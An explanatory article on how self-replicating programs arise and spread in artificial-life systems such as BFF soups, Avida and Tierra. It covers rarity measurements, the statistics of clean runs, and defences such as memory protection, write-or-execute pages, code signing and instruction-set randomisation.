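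SUBLEQ's single instruction takes three values a, b and c. It subtracts the number at address b from the number at address a, then jumps to c if the result is zero or less. A program has to build copying out of subtraction:

1. Subtract the target byte from itself, which leaves zero.
2. Do the same to a scratch byte.
3. Subtract the source from the scratch byte, which leaves the source's negative.
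4. Subtract the scratch byte from the target, which leaves the source's value.

Copying one byte once in SUBLEQ takes 12 bytes of code. To move on to the next byte, the program must also change the addresses inside its own instructions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the team could write is 60 bytes long. They then devised a variant, RSUBLEQ4, whose instruction subtracts one number from another and stores the result in a third place, so a single instruction can copy a byte by subtracting zero from it. The shortest replicator they wrote for RSUBLEQ4 is 25 bytes long.

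Planted replicators often took over in both versions. Random soups stayed almost uniformly random through billions of executions. One likely reason is that subtracting one random byte from another gives an equally random byte, so running the code hardly changes the soup's overall make-up. A copy instruction changes it by leaving two equal bytes where there were two unrelated ones.

### Comparing the substrates

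| Language and layout | Shared writable memory | Self-modification | Shortest known replicator | Outcome from random code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFF, soup | Joined pair, 128 bytes | Yes | Loop of 5 instructions, 16 bytes with its mirror image | Takeover in 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs |
| BFF, long tape | One tape | Yes | Not reported | Takeover; type depends on where the heads start |
| Forth, soup | Joined pair, 128 bytes | Yes | 1 byte | Takeover in nearly all runs within 1,000 epochs |
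| Forth, long tape, two versions | One tape | Yes | Hand-written one works; length not reported | None |
| Forth, long tape, third version | One tape | Yes | Working tail of 7 instructions | Takeover after about 180 billion instructions |
| Z80, grid | Joined pair, 32 bytes | Yes | At most 16 bytes, the length of a program | Several successive takeovers |
| 8080, long tape | One tape | Yes | 2 bytes | Takeover |
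| SUBLEQ, soup | Joined pair | Yes | 60 bytes | None |
| RSUBLEQ4, soup | Joined pair | Yes | 25 bytes | None |

The second and third columns never vary. Fischbacher describes the same shared features: sequences of symbols, and pairs of sequences that act on each other by rules under which a program can modify itself. Because every experiment had these features, the results can't show whether replicators need them. They do show that these features can be enough when a short replicator exists. A few bytes did the copying in the languages where replicators arose, and none arose in the two languages with the longest known replicators.

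The two failed Forth versions make even that claim less secure. They had shared writable memory, self-modification and copy instructions, yet replicators never took over. Fischbacher regards the difference between many short tapes and one long tape as superficial, because a long tape can imitate separate ones if its alphabet includes special start and end symbols. He also hopes that the emergence of replicators does not depend too strongly on a substrate's details. But his equivalence requires changing the rules to add those symbols. When a Forth instruction set was carried over to a different memory layout with smaller adjustments, takeover went from nearly certain to nonexistent. A designer should therefore test the memory layout that people will actually use.

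Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think that the length of the shortest replicator is critical, though probably not the only factor. Arithmetic supports this, since each additional byte that must take one exact value makes a chance match 256 times rarer. But many different strings can do the same job, and the study does not count them, so nobody can convert a length of 25 bytes into a probability. The results also don't separate the effect of length from the effect of a copy instruction, because SUBLEQ and RSUBLEQ4 have the longest replicators in the table and are also the only languages without an instruction made for copying. Separating the two would require a language that has such an instruction but only long replicators, and the study doesn't include one.

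In a soup, a program can only copy itself by overwriting a neighbour, because the number of tapes is fixed and each already holds a program. In other substrates, such as the Tierra-like system Avida, a program can allocate new memory, copy itself there and split off the copy.

Self-replicators can occur in random Avida code without a programmer writing them. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) reports a search through 3 billion random Avida sequences that found 170 self-replicators, or about one in 18 million. Random code can therefore contain replicators that never need to overwrite a neighbour. The search did not measure how often one would take over a population of random programs. Avida's instructions for allocating memory and splitting off a copy also make replication easier than it would be on an ordinary processor. A designer who stops programs from writing to each other's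 memory should still check whether they can request new memory and start something running in it.

### Reach, running time and borrowed execution

Older systems varied some features that the 2024 study held fixed. In Coreworld, which takes its rules from a game in which programs try to crash each other, experimenters could set how far each instruction could reach and how much running time each region of memory received. *Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) describes the first version as a ring of memory with ten kinds of instruction and at most 220 instruction pointers. An instruction can affect only addresses within a set distance, and executing it uses up a local resource that refills at a fixed rate.

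In "desert" conditions, where the resource was scarce, nothing really viable emerged. When it was plentiful and instructions could reach at least 100 or so addresses, two kinds of instruction sometimes took over much of the memory. MOV copies an instruction from one address to another, and SPL creates an additional instruction pointer. Together they form a mixture that sustains itself, since MOV makes more of both kinds and SPL supplies the pointers that run them. The mixture doesn't copy any exact sequence, so a test that looked for identical strings would miss it.

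Coreworld is weaker evidence about random code than later summaries suggest. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention the takeovers by MOV and SPL, but they don't mention that, in the 1989 account, those runs began with a planted replicator of eight instructions. Some of the replicator's faulty descendants were loops that kept copying single instructions, which changed the mix of instructions in memory enough for MOV and SPL to take hold. Rasmussen and colleagues believed that a suitably biased random start would have the same effect, but they don't report trying one. In a run with plentiful resources and no planted program, 212 of the 220 pointers ended up stuck on single instructions that jumped to themselves.

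Amoeba, a Tierra-like system that A. N. Pargellis introduced in 1996, starts from random instructions. Greenbaum and Pargellis note in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* that it has no write protection, so any program can overwrite any other. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute Amoeba's replicators to lucky starting code and mutations of imperfect copiers, and contrast them with the replicators in their own soups.

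A later version of Amoeba shows how a designer can overestimate the length of the shortest replicator. Its 32 instructions were chosen so that a random program would need nine essential ones to replicate. According to *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000), colonies arose in which each member had only seven. The members shared instruction pointers with their neighbours, so none of them needed code to keep its own. With 32 instructions to choose from, needing two fewer makes a suitable program roughly a thousand times more likely to arise by chance. Similarly, the 60-byte SUBLEQ replicator is only the shortest that the team managed to write as a single program, and a group of programs that ran parts of each other's code might need fewer bytes.

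## Measuring how often replicators appear and how often they spread

The 2024 comparison of languages counted takeovers. A takeover requires a working replicator to appear and its first few copies to survive long enough to multiply. A soup without a takeover may never have produced a replicator, or it may have produced dozens that died out before they could spread.

A designer needs to know how often replicators appear and how often they spread, because the two problems have different remedies. Changing the instruction set or the supply of random bytes can make replicators appear less often. Limiting which programs can write to which others stops replicators from spreading, however often they appear. When Knierim and colleagues blocked certain kinds of copying, replicators still appeared in their soups but no longer took over.

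### Programs tested before the first replicator

Knierim and colleagues used a detector that tests single programs, so they could stop measuring when the first replicator appeared instead of waiting for a takeover. Their main language is a dialect of BFF with a single copy instruction, which also advances the read head. They report very similar results in several other dialects. They measured effort by the number of programs tested, counting each interaction in a soup as two tests because it can change both programs.

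Across 100 soups, the first replicator appeared after an average of about 2.5 million interactions, or 5 million programs. The team then tested random 64-byte tapes one at a time without a soup, discarding each after its test. They drew the random bytes in four different ways.

| Where the programs come from | Programs tested per replicator | Compared with the soup |
|---|---|---|
| BFF soup | 5 million | – |
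| All 256 byte values equally likely | 29 million | 6 times slower |
| Bytes in the proportions a soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 3 times faster |
| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 | 11 times faster |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 53 times faster |

The paper reports the last speed-up as roughly 25 times, but its counts give 53. In the half-and-half mix, each byte has an equal chance of being an instruction or not, and every value within the chosen class is equally likely. This helps because only a small fraction of byte values are instructions. The value 64, which isn't an instruction, makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly 64 bytes apart, at the same place in each program, so the copying code doesn't have to line them up.

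### What interaction contributes

The 2024 runs in which replicators took over without mutation still show that interaction can produce a first replicator. The new figures show that interaction isn't necessary for producing one, at least in BFF, and isn't especially effective at it. This weakens the 2024 claim that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

The comparison could be unfair because sampling redraws all 64 bytes of a program at once, while an interaction in this dialect changes only 1 to 2% of the bytes until a replicator takes over. Knierim and colleagues therefore also ran a slower random process. They started from random programs, then repeatedly redrew each byte with a small probability and tested every program, without letting the programs interact. The table gives the number of programs tested per replicator, in millions.

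| Chance of redrawing each byte | All values equally likely | Soup's own mix | Half instructions | Half instructions, with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 950 | 35 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 440 | 19 | 4.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.52 |

The soup needs 5 million programs for a replicator to appear. At the same rate of change, mutation with uniform bytes needs 40 to 90 times as many, and mutation with the soup's own byte mix still needs two to four times as many. Mutation needs fewer programs than the soup only when someone has tuned the byte mix by hand. Knierim and colleagues limit their claim to "distributionally tuned random mutation", and the tuning is easy for anyone who knows which bytes are instructions. A soup does some of this tuning on its own, since running programs changes the proportions of bytes in memory. In BFF, then, interaction modestly helps replicators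 appear, but they cannot spread without it, because a program can take over others only by interacting with them.

Other substrates may need interaction, or at least execution, before any replicator can exist. Fischbacher describes a toy machine language whose tape starts with only three symbols. Its replicating sequence contains other symbols, so the chance of finding a replicator at the start is zero. Some programs made of the starting symbols change which symbols are on the tape when they run, and only then does the replicator become possible. Anyone who sampled only from the starting symbols would never find it and might conclude that the language is safe.

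Greenbaum and Pargellis describe a similar order of events in Amoeba. The mix of instructions becomes biased, then short building blocks spread through memory, and some of the blocks combine into replicators.

### Rarity in bits

Rates like these are easier to compare as powers of two. If one program in 2^k replicates, the replicators have a rarity of k bits, and picking one at random is as unlikely as guessing k coin flips correctly. One in 29 million is about 25 bits, and one in 94,000 is about 16.5. A computer that tries a million random programs a second tries about 2^45 in a year, so it will probably find any replicator with a rarity much below 45 bits.

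The length of the shortest known replicator gives only an upper bound on how rare replicators are, and that bound may be very loose. RSUBLEQ4's shortest known replicator is 25 bytes long, so if every byte had to be exactly right, the odds of producing it from random bytes would be 1 in 2^200. SUBLEQ's is 60 bytes long, which gives odds of 1 in 2^480.

The rarity of replicators is measured by the share of possible programs that replicate. If N is the number of possible programs and N_e the number that replicate, the rarity is −log(N_e/N), in bits if the logarithm is base 2. *From Entropy to Information* (Adami and LaBar, 2015) illustrates this with an imaginary language in which a string of letters replicates if it contains the word "origins". About one in 8 billion seven-letter strings does. A 1,000-letter string can contain the word at almost any position, so a larger share of strings that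 long replicate, even though there are astronomically more of them.

In the BFF dialect, the measured rarity of replicators is 25 bits. The minimal copying program is four bytes long, which sets a ceiling of 32 bits if all four must be exact. Those bytes can start at any of 61 places on a 64-byte tape, which lowers the figure by about 6 bits. Harmless bytes between the instructions allow more arrangements, but both heads must also reach suitable positions, which makes success less likely.

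Nobody has made the equivalent measurement for SUBLEQ. If a replicator would have spread once it existed, billions of executions without a takeover suggest a rarity of more than about 30 bits, but we would expect the same result whether the rarity was 40 bits or 400.

### Avida and Amoeba

Avida's designers mistakenly judged from program length that replicators were too rare to find at random, so experimenters usually started Avida with a hand-written replicator. The standard one has 15 instructions, each chosen from a set of 26. If it were the only replicator of its length, a thousand processors, each testing a million programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to find it.

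Adami and LaBar tested a billion random programs of that length and found 58 replicators. They counted a program only if its offspring could also reproduce, because many programs divided into two dead parts. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* reports that the density of replicators depends on the instruction set, and that Avida's standard set had changed since 1993. A measurement made before such a change may not hold after it.

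Program length had a small effect on how often replicators appeared. Adami and LaBar found 6 replicators per billion programs at 8 instructions, 106 at 30, and about 57 at 100. Extra length gives the working code more possible positions, but it also leaves more room for an instruction that ruins the program. The mix of instructions had a far larger effect. When they drew instructions in the proportions found in their 58 replicators, a billion programs yielded 14,495, an improvement of about 250 times, or 8 bits. Tuning the bytes in BFF also gains about 8 bits.

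How rare replicators are therefore depends on both the instruction set and the source of random code. A designer who samples uniform bytes may misjudge that rarity for a machine whose memory is full of leftover programs, which are likely to contain many copy and jump instructions.

For very short programs, a designer can test every possible program instead of sampling. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested all 209 billion Avida programs of eight instructions and found 914 replicators. All 914 contained the three instructions that allocate memory, copy an instruction and divide off the offspring. Complete searches of programs with five, six and seven instructions found no replicators. C G and Adami (2021), in *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world*, extended the search to nine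 instructions and found 36,171 replicators among 5.43 trillion programs.

The exhaustive search establishes with certainty that no seven-instruction program replicates when run alone, which sampling could not do. But each extra instruction multiplies the number of programs to test by 26. In a language with 256 byte values, a search as large as the nine-instruction one would cover every five-byte program but only a small fraction of six-byte programs.

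For Amoeba, Pargellis simplified Tierra's instruction set until about one in 100,000 random sequences of five instructions replicated. He later used a 32-instruction set that *Digital Life Behavior in the Amoeba World* describes as computationally universal. Replicators were 200 times rarer with that set, at about one random sequence in 20 million, but an ordinary computer could still find them easily.

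| Substrate and source of code | One replicator in | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Forth soup, one-byte copier, uniform bytes | 256 | 8 |
| Avida, 15 instructions, tuned mix | 69,000 | 16 |
| BFF dialect, tuned mix | 94,000 | 16.5 |
| Amoeba, first version | 100,000 | 17 |
| Avida, 15 instructions, uniform mix | 17 million | 24 |
| Amoeba, 32 instructions | 20 million | 24 |
| BFF dialect, uniform bytes | 29 million | 25 |
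| Avida, every 9-instruction program | 150 million | 27 |
| Avida, every 8-instruction program | 228 million | 28 |
| RSUBLEQ4, uniform bytes | Not measured | 200 at most |

### From one replicator to a takeover

Planting a replicator and recording how often it takes over measures spread directly. In the BFF soup, planted replicators took over within 128 epochs in 22% of trials. The 78% failure rate is weak protection, because a soup can keep producing replicators and a person can plant several copies. If replicators succeed or fail independently, the chance of a takeover is about 53% with three of them and 92% with ten.

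Planted replicators also spread in SUBLEQ and RSUBLEQ4, so both languages were safe in the 2024 runs only because replicators rarely appear on their own, and anyone could end that safety by loading a 60-byte program.

The appearance rate and the survival rate both have to come from the substrate in question, because an estimate that combines rates from different studies can be far off. In the 2024 runs, a soup of 131,072 tapes goes through about 17 million programs in 128 epochs. At one replicator per 5 million programs, each soup would have produced about three, and with a 22% survival rate for each replicator, about half of the soups would have had a takeover. Late arrivals would have had too little time to spread, which lowers the estimate, but the observed figure was 0.3%. Either replicators are much rarer in the 2024 language than in the newer dialect, or most of those that the detector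 counts are too weak to spread.

The result also depends on which replicator is planted. In each of 200 contests, C G and colleagues put ten copies of each of their 914 Avida replicators into one population, let them compete and evolve, and traced the most common program at the end back to its ancestor. Three replicators were the ancestor in 131 of the contests, and most of the others never won. A tester who planted one at random would usually choose one that never won and conclude that the substrate resists takeover.

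The replicators fall into two families with different copying methods. When each replicator evolved separately, only members of one family acquired new abilities. A designer who claims that nothing will evolve on a substrate should therefore test that claim by planting replicators from both families.

Fischbacher gives a reason to repeat these tests whenever the rules change. In the second version of his toy language, a small change to the rules leaves the replicator intact but makes it almost ineffective. An equally small change could presumably make a replicator much more effective.

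### How fast a takeover happens

A replicator that doubles each epoch has 2^t copies after t epochs and fills a mixed soup of n tapes in about log₂ n epochs. Real replicators spread more slowly because some meetings fail and copies increasingly meet one another. Even so, a replicator that grew by only half each epoch would fill a soup of 131,072 tapes in about 29 epochs, compared with 17 for one that doubled.

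On a two-dimensional grid, only the copies at the edge of a patch can overwrite new cells, so the time to fill the grid grows with its side length. The table assumes a perfect replicator that starts in the centre of a square grid, where programs reach two cells in each direction.

| Number of tapes | Mixed soup | Square grid |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 17 epochs | About 90 epochs |
| 1 million | 20 epochs | 250 epochs |
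| 1 billion | 30 epochs | About 7,900 epochs |

A thousandfold increase in size adds ten epochs to the takeover time in the mixed soup. Someone who inspected a mixed soup of a billion tapes every 50 epochs could find nothing at one inspection and a full takeover at the next. On the grid, the same increase in size multiplies the takeover time by more than 30, which gives an operator time to notice.

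### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a designer runs n independent soups and sees no takeover in any of them. If the true chance of a takeover per run is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. At any higher rate, n runs without a takeover would happen less than 5% of the time, so the designer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

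A thousand clean runs thus support a claim of less than 0.3% per run. Supporting a claim of less than one in a million takes 3 million clean runs. The runs must be independent, each with a fresh random start, so a thousand epochs of one soup count as only one run.

Adami and LaBar generated a billion random seven-letter strings and did not find "origins". From that result, the rule of three puts the word's rate below 3 in a billion. The true rate is known to be about 0.12 in a billion, so the bound is correct but about 24 times the true rate.

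Small samples can also mislead in the other direction, because finding no replicators does not mean that none exist. Eight-instruction Avida programs include 4.4 replicators per billion, so a random search of 100 million of them would find none nearly two times in three.

The bound also applies only to runs of the same size and length, with the same kind of starting code. Had all 1,000 of the short BFF runs been clean, the bound would still have been 0.3% per 128 epochs, which compounds to about 31% over 16,000 epochs if the rate stays constant. In Fischbacher's toy language the rate starts at zero and then rises, so clean short runs there would prove nothing about longer ones. A designer therefore has to test for as long as the substrate will be in use, or promise less.

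The same arithmetic works for planted replicators. If one never takes over in 1,000 independent runs, its chance of taking over in any one run is probably below 0.3%. That bound applies only to the replicator the designer planted, not to faster ones or to cooperating groups like the Amoeba colonies.

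## Protecting each program's memory

Replicators took over the BFF soups by overwriting their partners, so an obvious defence is to forbid programs from writing to each other's memory. Ray's Tierra is an early and detailed test of that rule, although he adopted it to keep his replicators intact long enough to evolve. He had noted that programs in simulations like Core Wars destroyed one another on contact.

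### Tierra's rule

Tierra's programs share one memory of about 60,000 instructions. A program owns the block it was created in and may own one more, which it gets with the allocate instruction. Only the owner may write to a block, but any program may read or run it. The divide instruction transfers ownership of the second block to the offspring, and the parent can then request another.

A program that can't overwrite its neighbours can still displace them. In Tierra, once programs fill about 80% of the memory, a part of the operating system that Ray called the reaper starts killing them to make room for new ones. It kills from the top of a queue. Newborns join at the bottom and programs that cause errors move up, so old and faulty programs tend to die first. Mutants could exploit this by requesting the whole memory, which would make the reaper clear it for them. A later version therefore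 refused any request for more than three times the parent's own size.

### A parasite from one flipped bit

Jumps in Tierra find their targets by pattern instead of by address. Ray used two do-nothing instructions, written here as 0 and 1, to build short patterns that mark places in the code. Each jump is followed by a pattern, and the system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary one. For example, a call followed by 0011 goes to the nearest 1100, which marks the start of the copying routine in the ancestor, Ray's hand-written 80-instruction program. The search is usually limited to 200 to 400 instructions, but it can continue past the edge of the program's own block.

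The ancestor marks its end with 1110. If one bit flips in instruction 42, the copying routine's marker also becomes 1110, and the program's search for its own end stops there. The program then calculates its length as 45 instructions, allocates a block of that size and copies only those instructions, so its offspring have no copying routine.

When the offspring calls the copying routine, the search finds no match in its own block and continues into neighbouring blocks. If a complete program is close enough, the offspring's instruction pointer moves there and runs that program's copying code. That code uses the address and length in the processor's registers, which are still the parasite's, so it copies the parasite.

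*Tierra Simulator V5.0* (Ray, 1998), the simulator's manual, shows this happening in a debugger display. The parasite's block starts at address 12,595, but its instruction pointer is at 12,572, inside another program. It has 7 of its 45 instructions left to copy, and it is writing them to a block it owns at address 30,199. The rule allows the parasite both to run the other program's code and to write to its own block.

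Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They did their hosts no direct harm but competed with them for memory and processor time. Short programs reproduce faster when every program gets the same slice of time, and parasites flourished in the runs that favoured small size. They couldn't eliminate the ancestor, because when hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from any copying routine to use it. Their failed calls counted as errors and moved them up the reaper's queue. The host and parasite populations rose and fell in cycles, as those of predators and prey do.

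### Resistant hosts and hijacked processors

Some hosts became resistant to parasites. Ray placed one 45-instruction parasite between two copies of a 79-instruction variant. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out, whereas it coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. Such variants dominated some soups for long periods, while new parasites kept appearing and failing. Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite overcame this resistance. Ray tested 15 versions of that length against the resistant host, and only one could persist.

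He didn't explain how the resistance worked. Class notes from Carleton University, *EvoSec 2025W Lecture 8* (2025), compare it to address-space randomisation, where an operating system loads code at unpredictable addresses so that attackers can't easily find it.

Other hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites, which went extinct. The example he describes differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions, and two of these changes let it exploit parasites. Its copying routine jumps straight into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the caller. After each copy, the hyper-parasite also measures itself again, which loads its own address and length into the processor's registers. When a parasite's processor runs this code, its registers end up holding the hyper-parasite's address and length, so it copies the hyper-parasite from then on.

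Parasitism worked in Tierra because write permission belongs to the processor, not to the code it is running. When a parasite runs its neighbour's code, that code runs on the parasite's processor and can therefore write to the parasite's memory blocks.

The same problem would arise if a designer added write protection to a BFF soup. The five-instruction copying loop would fail at its first write, because position 127 belongs to the partner. But execution can continue from the first tape into the second. If write permission belongs to the first program, code in the second tape could use it to copy itself over the first. This is a deduction from the rules, not an experimental result, but it suggests that write protection works only if execution also stops at the border between the tapes.

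After hyper-parasites eliminated the parasites, some programs evolved that could replicate only in groups. One 61-instruction type jumps to a pattern that marks its tail instead of its beginning. This works only if a similar program sits just before it in memory, because the jump then lands in that program's tail and execution continues into the beginning of the first. Programs of 27 instructions then invaded by occupying the space between two such neighbours and capturing the instruction pointer as it passed.

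Ray also made a cooperating pair by hand. He cut the ancestor into a 46-instruction program and a 64-instruction program, each missing a part that the other had. Neither could replicate alone, but both did when he put them together. A designer who tested programs one at a time would pass both as safe. If programs can run each other's code, the tests have to include groups.

Parasites also make it harder to guarantee that nothing will evolve. They copy inaccurately and move pieces of code between programs, probably because they don't distinguish live code from dead code or unfinished offspring. Ray found that this kept evolution going even with random mutation switched off. To stop it, he had to make the system reject any offspring that differed from its parent.

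### Adding read and execute protection

Tierra 4.0, released in September 1992, had full memory protection. According to Ray's 1998 manual, Tierra divides memory into a program's own blocks, other programs' blocks, and free memory, and the user can block any combination of reading, writing and execution for each. By default, the only restriction is that programs can't write to other programs' blocks.

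The version that Ray distributed on disk had only write protection switched on. To get the other two kinds, a user had to edit a configuration file and recompile the program. Ray explained that each kind of check took processor time and that write protection was "the only one likely to be used". The results he published in 1991 and 1992 come from runs with write protection alone, so the table's entries for the stricter settings are inferred from the rules.

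| Blocked for other programs' blocks | What it stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Overwriting, parasites, complete replicators |
| Writing | Overwriting a neighbour | Parasites, hyper-parasites, theft of code, complete replicators |
| Writing and reading | Also theft of code, meaning copying a neighbour's instructions into one's own offspring | Parasites, which run the neighbour's code where it lies; complete replicators |
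| Writing and execution | Overwriting, parasites, hyper-parasites, groups that share code | Theft of code, complete replicators |
| All three | All of the above | Complete replicators |

The reaper doesn't erase the programs it kills, so their code stays in memory until another program overwrites it. If a user prevents programs from executing each other's memory blocks but leaves free memory executable, a parasite could still run a dead host's copying routine.

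The ancestor survives in every row because it never needs another program's memory, only its own two blocks and the allocate and divide instructions, which every program may use.

Full isolation might even help the fastest replicators, because it would stop parasites, which may keep them from crowding out the rest. Ray ran a mixture of 20 hosts of different lengths for 30 million instructions, and only the eight shortest remained. When he added a parasite to the same mixture and ran it for the same time, 16 types were left, counting the parasite. This was a single experiment, run with mutation off.

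Complete replicators also improve once protection keeps them intact. The ancestor's copying loop has six steps. Four carry out the copying, and the other two test whether the copy is finished and jump back to the start. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a program, found after a run of 15 billion instructions, that repeated the four copying steps three times in each pass. This is a standard programming technique called loop unrolling, which reduces overhead. In other experiments, programs became up to 5.75 times more efficient within a few hours. A designer who measures only how fast the planted ancestor spreads would therefore underestimate what its descendants could do.

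### Separate memories in Avida

Avida protects memory more strictly than Tierra does by default. Each organism has its own memory and virtual processor, and under the basic instruction set no organism can access another's memory. Tierra's kind of parasite can't exist under these rules, because a program without copying code can't run a neighbour's.

Self-replicators still thrive in Avida. A parent builds its copy in its own memory, and when it divides, the system places the offspring on a grid, killing any organism already in that spot. A replicator can therefore take over the whole population without writing to another program's memory.

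Parasites returned when experimenters let programs inject code into others. In experiments that Luis Zaman and colleagues published in 2014, a parasite's injected code ran alongside the host's program and took part of the host's processor time. A parasite could infect only hosts that carried out at least one of the same logical operations as it did. Hosts evolved to carry out different operations, the parasites evolved to match them, and the hosts ended up with more complex abilities than hosts that evolved without parasites.

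The injection instruction broke the isolation even though each organism still had its own memory. So a designer who claims a substrate isolates its programs has to check the memory permissions and every instruction and system service that can carry code from one program to another.

### Processes on ordinary computers

Modern operating systems provide the strictest setting in the table, giving each running program, or process, its own memory. *EvoSec 2025W Lecture 8* describes each Tierra organism as basically a process, except that it can read and execute the others. On an ordinary computer, the processor translates every address a program uses through a table that the operating system keeps for that process. The program has no address for another process's memory unless the operating system has put that memory in its table. This resembles the separate territories of the non-talking heads,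 but there is no proof of the separation, and many services let processes affect one another.

One of those services creates processes. When a process on a Unix-like system calls a function named fork, the operating system starts a second process with the same code and data. A program that does nothing except call fork in an endless loop is a self-replicator called a fork bomb. The number of processes doubles with every round, so 20 rounds would produce about a million if the system never refused. The program contains no copying code and never touches another process's memory, because the operating system does all of the copying that Ray's ancestor had to do itself, one instruction at a time.

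Limiting how many processes a user may start can stop a fork bomb, but it rations resources without isolating programs. Isolating memory also doesn't stop programs from spreading through other channels. Unix already gave each process its own memory when Cohen tested his viruses on it in 1983, and the viruses spread through files that people shared and ran.

Process isolation does not protect programs from each other when they share one process, as Tierra's programs do, and as the tapes of a BFF soup do on a laptop. The interpreter has to protect them instead. Without help from the hardware, each check slows the interpreter down, which is why Ray left two kinds of protection off.

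### When the hardware fails

Isolation also assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it, which isn't quite true of real memory chips. Their cells sit so close together that rapidly reading one row many thousands of times can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. A process can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change memory it has no permission to write, just by reading its own. If the flipped bit is in a table that translates addresses, the process may gain access to other processes' memory.

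Manufacturers responded with on-chip defences that try to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours before bits flip. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google presented an attack called Phoenix that gets around these defences in DDR5, the current generation of main memory for desktop computers and servers. It flipped bits in all 15 memory modules they tested, all from one manufacturer, and they used it to gain full control of a desktop computer with default settings. Refreshing the memory more often blocked the attack but slowed the computer somewhat.

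Random code is very unlikely to carry out an attack like this, because the reads have to follow a precise pattern in step with the chip's refresh cycle. A designer who relies on isolation only to stop replicators from arising by chance can mostly ignore the risk. If the isolation has to contain a replicator that somebody has planted, the memory chips also have to resist such attacks.

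## Keeping data from being run as code

A designer can let programs copy anything into each other's memory but prevent the copies from running, which blocks the last step of the copying loop. Processors, operating systems and phones use versions of this defence, so the evidence comes from machines in daily use as well as from soups.

### Separate memories and write-or-execute pages

The oldest method keeps instructions and data in physically separate memories. Engineers call this a Harvard architecture, after the Harvard Mark I, a 1944 computer that read its instructions from punched paper tape. Many small microcontrollers still use a similar design. Ordinary load and store instructions reach only the data memory, so the loop fails at step 2, where it should copy its first byte of code. A program could carry a description of itself as data, as von Neumann's machine does, and copy that, but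 the copy would stay in data memory, and the processor never fetches instructions from there.

A machine like this could not be updated if nothing could write to its program memory, so manufacturers usually add a special instruction or a small loader that can. A program that gains control of either one can make its copies run.

Most computers keep code and data in one memory, divided into pages that each have their own permissions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the usual protection, Data Execution Prevention, which makes a region either readable and writable or executable. Under this write-or-execute rule, the copying loop completes steps 1 to 4 and produces a perfect copy, but the processor stops with an error at the copy's first instruction. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar,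 2026) dates hardware support for this rule to AMD's no-execute bit of 2003, about three decades after the first descriptions of the attacks it blocks.

The rule has to prevent a tape from being written at one time and run later. Suppose that in every BFF pair the first tape were executable but not writable and the second were writable but not executable. The five-instruction loop writes nothing to its own tape until it has copied all 64 bytes, so it would finish copying before it caused an error. In some later epoch the partner's tape would come first in its pair and be executable, so the copy would run. This follows from the rules of BFF, though nobody appears to have tried it. Permanently barring a tape from running once another program has written to it would stop the loop, but it would also prevent any program from building another.

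Ordinary systems face the same choice because of just-in-time compilers, which translate a script into machine code while it runs. This makes web pages much faster, but the compilers must write bytes and then execute them. Operating systems usually let them switch a page from writable to executable, which follows the rule at any given moment but still lets a program run bytes it has written. Apple bars most iPhone apps from making this switch, so those apps must run scripts more slowly. Its Lockdown Mode, meant for people at high risk of targeted attacks, also turns off just-in-time compilation in the browser.

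### Signed code

With code signing, a publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from a program's bytes. The operating system checks the signature before running the program and rejects unsigned code. Random bytes have a negligible chance of forming a valid signature, so signing is a very strong defence against replicators that arise by accident.

Signature checking is weaker against replicators that people write, because a signed program can copy itself along with its signature, and an exact copy passes the check. The check rejects only altered copies, so it does more to stop evolution than to stop spread. A valid signature identifies who vouched for a program but doesn't show what it does, so somebody still has to inspect the program before signing it.

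Every update and plug-in needs a signature too. Whoever holds the keys decides what people can run on their own machines.

### A private instruction set for each program

Instruction-set randomisation lets the processor try to run a copy but scrambles the copy's instructions. Each process gets its own secret encoding of the machine's instructions, made, for example, by combining every byte with a key. According to *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (2017), the processor decrypts each instruction as it fetches it. Code from elsewhere lacks the right encoding, so it decrypts into something the processor can't execute.

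In a soup, this defence would depend on the length of the key. If each of the 131,072 places in a BFF soup had a random one-byte key, a replicator's copy would decode correctly in only one place in 256, but that is still about 512 places. Longer keys would fix this. The copy instruction must also move the encoded bytes unchanged. If the substrate decoded them on reading and encoded them again on writing, every copy would be ready to run in its new place.

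A key that belongs to the running processor should also defeat Tierra's parasites, since a neighbour's copying routine would decode as noise under the parasite's key. It does not stop an attacker from misusing a program's own code. *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption* (2017) points out that instructions already in a process's memory still decrypt correctly when an attacker redirects the process to them. The paper also cites earlier work in which learning the key for part of the memory was enough to compromise the whole system.

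Hardware requirements and overhead have limited the use of instruction-set randomization. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) reports that most schemes need special hardware. Its own version, built in the processor's microcode instead, had an average overhead of 2.5 times across five example programs. A just-in-time compiler or plug-in loader would also need the key, so a replicator that could submit its copy to one of them would get the copy properly encoded.

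### Interpreters turn data back into code

All four defences apply to machine instructions, but an interpreter runs programs that the processor treats as data. Self-replicating programs can therefore still take over a BFF simulation on a laptop that enforces write-or-execute without exception.

Interpreters also exist in places few people think of as programmable. Many fonts, for example, contain small programs that adjust the shapes of letters. Even a list of addresses can act as a program if it makes a process run pieces of its existing code in a chosen order.

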